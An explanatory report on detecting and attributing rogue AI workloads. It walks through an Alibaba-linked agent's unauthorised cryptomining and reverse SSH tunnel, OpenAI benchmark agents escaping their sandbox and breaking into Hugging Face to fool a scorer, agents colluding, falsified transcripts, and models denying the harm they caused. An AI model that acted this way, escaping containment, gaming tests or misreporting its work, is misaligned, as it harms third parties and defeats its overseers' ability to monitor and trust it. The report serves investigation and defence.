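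The cost C is fairly easy to estimate. Google Cloud warns that following its response plan might affect operations, and a customer may be running a hospital's booking system on the suspect machine. D is much harder to estimate, because a rogue workload might waste some electricity or spread to many other machines. An operator that assumes a very large D will cut off many honest customers.

Partial restrictions reduce C. If the operator limited a suspect machine's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying the 119-gigabyte Qwen model would take about 26 hours, whereas Air and colleagues' agents completed a whole replication in an hour or less. The limit would hardly affect an ordinary text service, but it would affect a customer that streams video. The operator could also stop the account from creating new machines while it investigates.

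If the operator keeps watching, it may find other accounts, a shared wallet or the person in charge. Cutting the connection could warn the suspect, and an agent that still controls its machine might delete its logs. The operator can prevent the deletion by pausing the virtual machine from the hypervisor, which stops every program at once and keeps the memory intact. Copies elsewhere might still react when the paused one stops responding. If the workload is attacking other people's computers, it is hard to justify watching any longer, because the victims have not agreed to the further harm.

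### How developers traced cryptomining to their own agent

The ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, a group of developers linked to Alibaba, carried out such an investigation while building ROME, an AI agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. The team described the investigation on 31 December 2025 in *Let It Flow*, a technical report mostly about training agents.

The agents practised in sandboxes, isolated environments where they could run code, and the developers' systems logged their actions. Software around each sandbox was meant to control its outgoing connections. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptomining.

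The team initially suspected a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred across several training runs, at irregular times. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and training records, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs for those episodes showed that it had started the steps that led to the traffic.

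The team found that GPUs meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency. In the instance the team called most striking, an agent had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. A reverse tunnel starts inside a network and lets an outside computer send commands back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The task instructions included no request for mining or a tunnel, and the tasks required neither.

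The team tightened the restrictions and changed the training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The team also built practice tasks with hidden security traps, such as malicious files in a code collection, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour.

The agent mined on its owner's GPUs without authorisation, but strictly speaking it was not a rogue AI workload. The developers had authorised it to run, and their account doesn't describe it copying itself.

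#### What the logs leave open

Matching timestamps showed which episodes produced the traffic, but they can't show why. A reader replying to sfv in *sfv's Shortform* suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. They argued that a reverse tunnel is almost useless to an agent already inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. A malicious package would also fit the timestamps, because it would run when the agent ran code. The team's description of the logs is evidence against an intruder who acted without the agent, but it is weaker evidence against the package theory because the team summarises the log entries without quoting them.

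It is also unclear which model did the mining. A commenter in the forum discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* noticed that the team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but describes it in a section about preparing data. Other models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, generated some of ROME's training examples, so one of them may have been responsible.

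The title of that discussion refers to the idea that the agent wanted money to complete its task. The team called the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect but never said that the agent had reasoned this way. The discussion also quotes a post on X that attributes a later explanation to Alibaba, in which a model doing a security audit had simulated a miner so it would have a suspicious program to investigate. This second-hand explanation could account for the mining, but it doesn't mention the tunnel.

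#### Why this case was easy to find

The same organisation had access to the firewall alerts, the servers and the agent's logs. The firewall was outside the sandbox and kept raising alerts. Mining traffic also has a very high likelihood ratio on a training server, because training does not involve mining.

An operator investigating a rented server would have the firewall alerts, but the tenant would hold the agent's logs. An agent that only ran inference for its own purposes would also produce no mining traffic. The ROME case is therefore good evidence that matching logs can identify the source of an alarm, but it doesn't show that an operator would receive an alarm about a more careful agent.

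### What providers can share with each other

The ROME team's account gave other operators little to search for, because it didn't include the address at the other end of the tunnel. A useful indicator to share is one that honest customers almost never have. Suppose one provider confirms a rogue account and shares the address of the private cryptocurrency wallet that paid for it. If 20% of the remaining rogue accounts used that wallet and one in a million honest accounts did (invented figures again), a match would have a likelihood ratio of 200,000 and would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 67%, compared with 23% from the three general signs.

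A payment address belonging to a large currency exchange would be nearly useless as a signal, because thousands of honest customers may pay from it. Providers can also share a digital fingerprint of an agent's code, but changing a single character of the code changes the fingerprint, so it would be better to share a description of how the code behaves as well.

#### Legal protection that keeps expiring

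US law generally forbids cloud providers from disclosing the contents of customers' files or messages. It is more permissive about sharing other customer records with another company, but providers may still fear customer lawsuits or antitrust claims. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for information about cyber threats. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the act includes an antitrust exemption and overrides other laws that might prevent sharing.

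The act first expired on 30 September 2025, as Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) records. Congress has since revived it through short extensions, though it lapsed again briefly in early 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the current expiry date as 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but by early November the Senate had not begun floor debate on the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that sharing between companies could collapse without the act's explicit permission.

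Even when the act is in force, it may not cover every rogue workload. An agent that scans other networks or steals passwords is clearly a cyber threat, but one that pays for its server and does ordinary programming may not be. A provider's lawyers might hesitate to share that tenant's name based on a 23% probability.

#### The channels available in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the industry body's members signed in March 2025. Under the agreement, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can share information about weaknesses in frontier models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, such as detecting unauthorised access. The Forum reports that the first year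 led to concrete improvements at its members, though it doesn't say how many.

This agreement would cover information about an agent that steals or attacks a frontier model, but it is less clear whether it covers payment details for a tenant running a public Qwen model. Three of the members belong to companies with very large cloud businesses. The smaller firms that rent out GPUs are not members, and a rogue agent might well prefer those firms.

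Competitors cooperate when they face the same loss. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced plans to share information through the Forum about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). A provider has less to gain from reporting a rogue tenant that pays its bills, because the harm may fall on somebody else and the report may embarrass the provider. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and that they will hold back if joining a voluntary exchange exposes them to mandatory reporting.

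The US Treasury runs a newer channel called Gold Eagle. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups calling it a clearinghouse where companies and government agencies work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities. These groups say it depends on the 2015 act, so it could be at risk if the act lapses again. Gold Eagle may help fix the vulnerabilities that agents use to break in, but it is not meant for comparing suspicious customers.

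Providers could start by sharing only details from confirmed cases, such as wallets, control addresses and the agent's own code. Sharing lists of customers who are only suspected would be riskier, because one false alarm could cut an honest start-up off from several providers. If each provider then treated the others' suspicion as independent evidence, the start-up would look guiltier each time another provider repeated the mistake.

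### Requiring honest workloads to identify themselves

An operator could instead require every legitimate workload to carry a digitally signed label naming the responsible person or company. It would then investigate only the workloads without one.

This requires almost complete compliance. Suppose a cloud has a million accounts, ten of them rogue, and no rogue account has a label. If 99% of honest accounts comply, about 10,000 honest accounts remain unlabelled, and only 0.1% of all unlabelled accounts are rogue. At 99.9% compliance, 1% of them would be rogue. The unlabelled honest accounts would probably belong to disorganised customers who let their labels expire.

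The operator could refuse to run unlabelled workloads, but that would give a rogue agent a strong reason to get a label. The agent could steal an account and use the account owner's label, or apply for its own through a shell company. The label would therefore be only as reliable as the identity check behind it. Labels could even make detection worse if investigators trusted labelled workloads too much. The ROME agents, for example, would have carried a valid label because their developers had started them.

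Labels would also miss machines whose owners don't take part, such as a hijacked office server or a private cluster. Labeling would burden honest customers. A student would have to register a weekend experiment, and a small company whose software starts thousands of short jobs a day would have to label each one. Customers that use confidential computing might have to reveal more about their work than they want to.

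The idea is more practical inside one organisation. A university can require every job on its GPU cluster to name a user and a project, and its scheduling software can reject jobs that don't. An intruder could still use a stolen login, but staff could ask the named user whether the job was theirs. If users submitted 5,000 jobs a week and staff checked a random 2%, staff would ask 100 short questions a week.

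## Tracing a workload to a model, an owner and a cause

After confirming that a workload is unauthorised, an investigator still has to attribute it, which means identifying the machine or account, the model, the responsible party and the cause. The cause may be a human instruction, an error or the AI's own initiative. Each finding needs its own evidence, and establishing one may not help establish the others.

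In the best-documented example, the model-sharing company Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Hugging Face knew which of its machines and credentials the agent had used, but not which model it was or who was running it. Four days later, OpenAI realised that the break-in came from its own agents. Published accounts still differ on why the agents did it.

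### Machines and accounts that belong to other victims

A suspicious connection leads to a machine, but the owner of that machine may be another victim. OpenAI described the agents' route in a technical report in August. The agents sent commands from a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, who used it for an application that required no login. They stored files in an account on another platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a password or key that had leaked onto the internet. On Hugging Face, they used some of the 14 access tokens they had found in a public dataset. An investigator who followed only accounts and addresses would have reached the Modal customer, the owner of the Organization 1 account and several Hugging Face users, none of whom took part in the attack.

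An intermediate machine can still hold useful evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it reconstructed events. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the Modal customer's container, then matched them with its own platform's records.

### Identifying the model

If investigators can copy the files on a machine, they can start by computing each file's hash, a digital fingerprint, and comparing it with the hashes that distribution sites publish for the original open-weight models. A match identifies an unmodified model almost with certainty. The check fails on a copy that somebody has fine-tuned or compressed.

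Investigators can then compare the weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, and compression rounds the weights but keeps their overall pattern. A modified copy therefore tends to resemble its parent much more than it resembles an unrelated model. Long retraining, merging several models, or reordering the network's internal units makes the comparison harder. The comparison fails for a new model trained to imitate another model's outputs, because the two may share no weights.

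#### Fingerprints in the outputs

If investigators can't get the model's files but can question it, they can compare its answers with those of known models. Pasquini and colleagues reported in *LLMmap* (2024) that eight questions were enough to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Intruders already use a crude form of this method, since the decoys recorded them asking how many American states there are.

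Recorded text can also serve as evidence. Suppose investigators have a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and can run two candidate models, A and B. They calculate how probable each model finds each token, given everything before it:

log likelihood ratio = Σ [log p_A(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) − log p_B(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})]

Small differences in probability compound over many tokens. If A gave each token a probability 1% higher than B did, 1,000 tokens would favour A by about 21,000 to 1.

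That figure assumes that investigators know the model's prompt and sampling settings. The calculation also compares only the listed candidates, so if the real model isn't among them, it still ranks another model first, probably a related one. An intruder's commands are also weak evidence of which model wrote them, because many models would type the same command.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events when it said it did not know which model was involved. It suggested that the model was either hosted, with its safeguards bypassed, or open-weight and unrestricted. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. No outsider could have had samples from the unreleased model for comparison.

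Similar tools on two machines don't prove that the same model wrote them. On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator who matched the code would have linked the two attacks correctly but could have named the wrong model for the later one.

#### Provider logs and physical traces

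The model provider's logs are better evidence when they exist. If investigators find an odd file name that the agent invented, the provider can search its stored requests and replies for the same name. A match gives the model version, the time and the account. The search fails if content logging was off. If the agent used a stolen key, the account identifies only the key's owner.

Side channels can reveal a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (Maia et al., 2022) reconstructed the structure of a network running on a GPU from the readings of a $3 magnetic sensor held near the GPU's power cable. Each kind of layer left a recognisable magnetic pattern, and the researchers corrected mistakes by checking that neighbouring layers fit together. The networks of that period were far smaller than today's language models.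 A method presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026 measures a GPU's electromagnetic emissions from much farther away.

A longer range helps if investigators can't enter a building, but they still have to know which building to visit. Architecture is also a weak identifier for open-weight models, because every fine-tuned copy has the same layers as its parent. A rogue copy of Qwen could have the same architecture as a shop's customer-service copy.

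Identifying an open-weight model, even with certainty, does little to show who is responsible. If the model is closed, identifying it narrows the suspects to the developer, its customers and anyone who might have stolen the weights.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. They found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. They also used Artifactory to leave one another messages, although each was supposed to work alone.

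The table combines OpenAI's account of each day with the number of actions Hugging Face recovered, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| July 2026 | Actions recovered | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | Reached the internet and set up a message board |
| 9 | 3,779 | Took control of the Modal customer's container |
| 10 | 1,135 | Found the 14 Hugging Face tokens and shared them |
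| 11 | 7,677 | Broke into Hugging Face's production servers |
| 12 | 3,892 | Spread to more clusters and downloaded a private benchmark file |
| 13 | 1,130 | Downloaded source code before Hugging Face cut them off |

These total 17,613 actions, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600. It could count only the actions it recovered, so the agents may have taken more.

#### Why the published dates differ

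Some accounts date the attack to 9–13 July and others to 11–13 July. The longer period starts with the first action that Hugging Face recovered, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still working on other people's machines. The shorter period covers the break-in at Hugging Face itself, where, according to OpenAI, a production server first leaked internal data at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran an agent's command at 16:07. The agents had escaped onto the internet on 8 July, so the start can correctly be dated to 8, 9 or 11 July, depending on which event is counted.

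The accounts still differ on two times. Dubach, a blogger who worked through Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34, perhaps because the two companies had different logs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports from an OpenAI conference talk that the company first contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, but the later technical report says 17 July. Neither difference affects when OpenAI recognised its agents.

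#### What Hugging Face noticed and recovered

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when the language model it uses to sort security alerts connected several of them. By the time the company cut off the agents on 13 July, they had been taking data from its production servers for more than two days, mostly over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

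The company then used other AI agents to analyse the logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own hardware. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. By 27 July it had grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters and decrypted most of the code and data that the agents had tried to conceal.

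Some of the evidence was in public view throughout. The agents stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories, and compromised servers collected new instructions from one of them every five seconds. The security firm HiddenLayer found two such repositories and retrieved 510 of the 544 files listed in them (*Dead Drops in Public*, 2026). The files included live passwords and keys, four systems for controlling hijacked servers, and internal Hugging Face settings. They covered less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign.

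HiddenLayer could not determine from these files who had built the tools. The files included both carefully written encryption and an eight-line password stealer with almost no error handling, so the quality of any one tool was weak evidence of who made it. The agents also repeated work and guessed file names when they could have listed the folder. This behavior seems unlike that of a careful human team, but it would be consistent with many different AI agents.

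#### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI found the link while investigating a different attack. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring system flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Agents in new ExploitGym runs were attacking OpenAI's own servers. Staff traced the activity to the benchmark and began stopping the runs at 17:37.

The investigation led to the Organization 1 account, where the agents had stored files. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of a break-in to its own systems. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

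The shared credentials alone could have meant that one outside intruder had stolen from both companies. The name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence made it more likely that the activity came from OpenAI, although an intruder could have used that server as a relay. OpenAI could settle the question because it had records of what its agents had done. Hugging Face had no access to those records and might have treated the server as another hijacked machine if OpenAI hadn't called.

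OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but as a worried customer asking whether the break-in had exposed OpenAI's data. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after the first disclosure and that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

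OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises several signs that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, an alert about network scanning led staff to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to communicate and move around the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory, staff found an unauthorised administrator account there. They rebuilt the system, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. In both cases OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible but underestimated what they might do next.

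OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

### How long attribution took

The table compares the break-in with other incidents involving AI developers' own models. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention the Australian case in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). The date in that row is when the investigation opened, which was after the agent's visits.

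| Incident | Date of the act | Who noticed or disclosed it, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents scan OpenAI's research network | June 2026 | OpenAI, from a network-scanning alert on 27 June | Short: staff traced it while handling the alert |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by connecting several security alerts | Nine days from the first access; seven from the cut-off |
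| Agents attack OpenAI's own servers | 19 July 2026 | OpenAI, from an alert about account activity | Under six hours from the alert |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to four months until disclosure |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australian health portals, including one for Medicare statistics | Before an investigation in September 2026 | The Australian government opened the investigation | Unclear |

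The delay for Anthropic is measured to the public announcement, so the company may have identified its models earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the attacker at Hugging Face went unidentified for about a week. That is consistent with the time from the cut-off to OpenAI's discovery.

OpenAI identified its agents within hours when an alarm came from its own network, but attribution took more than a week and depended partly on luck when the alarm came from another company. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's servers on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to search the Organization 1 account. A handful of incidents is too few to estimate a typical delay, especially since they include only cases that somebody discovered and made public.

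In these cases the models ran on their developers' systems or in authorised tests, so developers had logs to search. The same was true of ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency. The agents at Hugging Face ran their control programs on other people's servers without permission, but they were not a fully rogue AI workload, because OpenAI had authorised the models to run.

An AI that hosts its own model would leave no logs with a developer. The owner of a compromised machine might recover thousands of commands, as Hugging Face did, and still be unable to identify the model or who was responsible.

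### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to cheat on the benchmark by stealing its solutions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also describes an attempt to obtain the answers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a somewhat different motive. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

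METR found that the agents worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. An investigator could hardly have learned this motive from the commands alone, because a search for answers and a search for the scorer's code would look much the same.

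The agents' reasoning is also imperfect evidence. They had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In some, the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its monitors use. Both statements could be true, because an unaltered log can still contain a misleading command. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and it says those agents were often unreliable.

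#### Instruction, error and initiative together

The case is hard to classify as human instruction, error or the AI's own initiative. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, though not Hugging Face's. It had also given many of them tasks that were probably impossible, because no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

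The agents then chose to attack, although METR found that some recognised the attack was outside their assignment. OpenAI's review of earlier training found that the research model had sometimes received rewards for probing its surroundings or using improper shortcuts, and that such probing had become more common during one training run. This helps explain the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't show that they would have behaved differently without those rewards.

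METR says investigators need more access to answer that question. According to The Decoder's summary of METR's proposals, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Retraining a model without the suspected data would be a stronger test. Few victims could obtain such access, and only a developer could afford to retrain a large model.

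Investigators can identify the responsible party without settling the cause. Werner argues in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that an organisation remains responsible for an agent that it built, tested with loosened safeguards and failed to contain. The cause could still matter in court. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the US law against computer break-ins, and a reader replied that intent would be difficult to prove. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

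### Rebuilding an incident without the suspected cause

Wang and colleagues have tested suspected causes by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, released in November 2026, rebuilds a reported incident offline in two versions, one with the suspected cause and a matched control that lacks only that cause. Current models then attempt the same task in both.

If h is the reported harm and H the hazard, the effect for a model M is:

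τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The term "do" means that the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves. If harm is much more common with the hazard than without it, the hazard can cause that harm. A program decides whether harm occurred by checking the final state of files, accounts or messages, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's description of what happened.

In a simple example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database in July 2025. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In the rebuilt version, running an ordinary software test erased the live records, while in the control the same test used a temporary database. Agents erased records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

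The result was clearer for the Australian health portal, where agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with a saved sign-in available in the browser and in none of the 30 control sessions. The estimated effect is 93 percentage points. This supports the saved sign-in as a sufficient cause in the simulation, though the replication can't show what the original agent was thinking.

#### What "89% reproduced" means

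Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. In 89% of the replications, at least one session ended in the reported harm. Across five current models, 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard caused harm, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

The 89% also combines results from several rounds of work. The five models reproduced 57 of the 108 replications in the main experiment, and 32 of those met the researchers' statistical standard for supporting the suspected cause. Another 39 reproduced later, 23 with older or weaker models and no change to the replication, and 16 after the researchers gave agents more time, restored details of the product or made other corrections.

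The figure is therefore good evidence that most of these reports describe something AI agents can do, but weaker evidence that each report is right about the cause. Two different hazards could produce the same harm, and an investigator who tested only one might stop too early. The 12 replications that still failed do not rule out the suspected causes, since most of the reports left out what the agent had read and done beforehand.

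#### The Hugging Face replication

For the Hugging Face incident, Wang and colleagues tested only how the agents began to cooperate. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they could not finish because another agent had received their key. In one version, a configuration file listed a message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there, the first after 62 seconds. When the file listed a read-only copy of some software instead, none of the 70 agents posted, even though the board was still running.

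This supports the idea that a visible shared channel can lead agents with impossible tasks to cooperate. In a separate version, 39 of 50 such agents posted even though their instructions forbade messaging other workers. That version also included a sentence about scoring that was missing from the original reports, so the rule may not be the only change that affected how many agents posted.

The replication did not include the escape or the attack. It also used a different company's model, so it doesn't test whether OpenAI's training made its agents more likely to go further.

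### When two causes leave the same traces

Suppose a criminal tells one agent to copy itself to as many machines as possible, and another agent decides to do the same on its own. Both agents need to scan networks, steal passwords and move their weights, and they could use the same model and tools. The owner of an attacked machine usually cannot see the criminal's instruction, and a trace that is equally likely under both explanations doesn't make either one more probable.

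In the evidence from Hugging Face, HiddenLayer found tools for copying disk backups and searching a whole cloud account, far more than an agent would seem to need for cheating on a test. It concluded that nothing in the files distinguished the agents from an intruder with much broader aims. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly describes the techniques as familiar, though the speed and autonomy were new.

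The agent's instructions are the most direct evidence of human direction. Symantec could tell that people were behind the agent its decoy recorded because the decoy captured the agent's instructions. Payments to a person or regular human logins would also be evidence of it. But someone can start an agent with one sentence and then leave it alone for a year, so a lack of later contact doesn't show that the agent acted on its own initiative. Missing instructions are also weak evidence of that if the agent could delete its files.

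Past incidents are only a limited guide to the starting odds. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, but they had excluded cases in which the agent's owner was malicious, so the figure doesn't measure how often criminals direct agents that seem to act alone. In most of the 62, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, which is quite different from trying to keep itself running.

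Asking the agent what it did is unreliable. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them.

Investigators who obtain both the model and a complete transcript could instead rerun the decision. Wang and colleagues did this for 208 harmful sessions. They stopped each session just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times, both with the original text and after changing one part of it. In 118 sessions, at least one change removed most of the harm. The most common cause was a task that asked for the harmful step. In 13 sessions, the agent had followed text written by an attacker.

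The same method could test whether a rogue agent would still copy itself if a suspected instruction were removed. If it did, the instruction probably wasn't necessary, although training or something earlier in the transcript could still have caused the behaviour. If the agent controlled the machine, investigators would also have to confirm that it had not edited the transcript.
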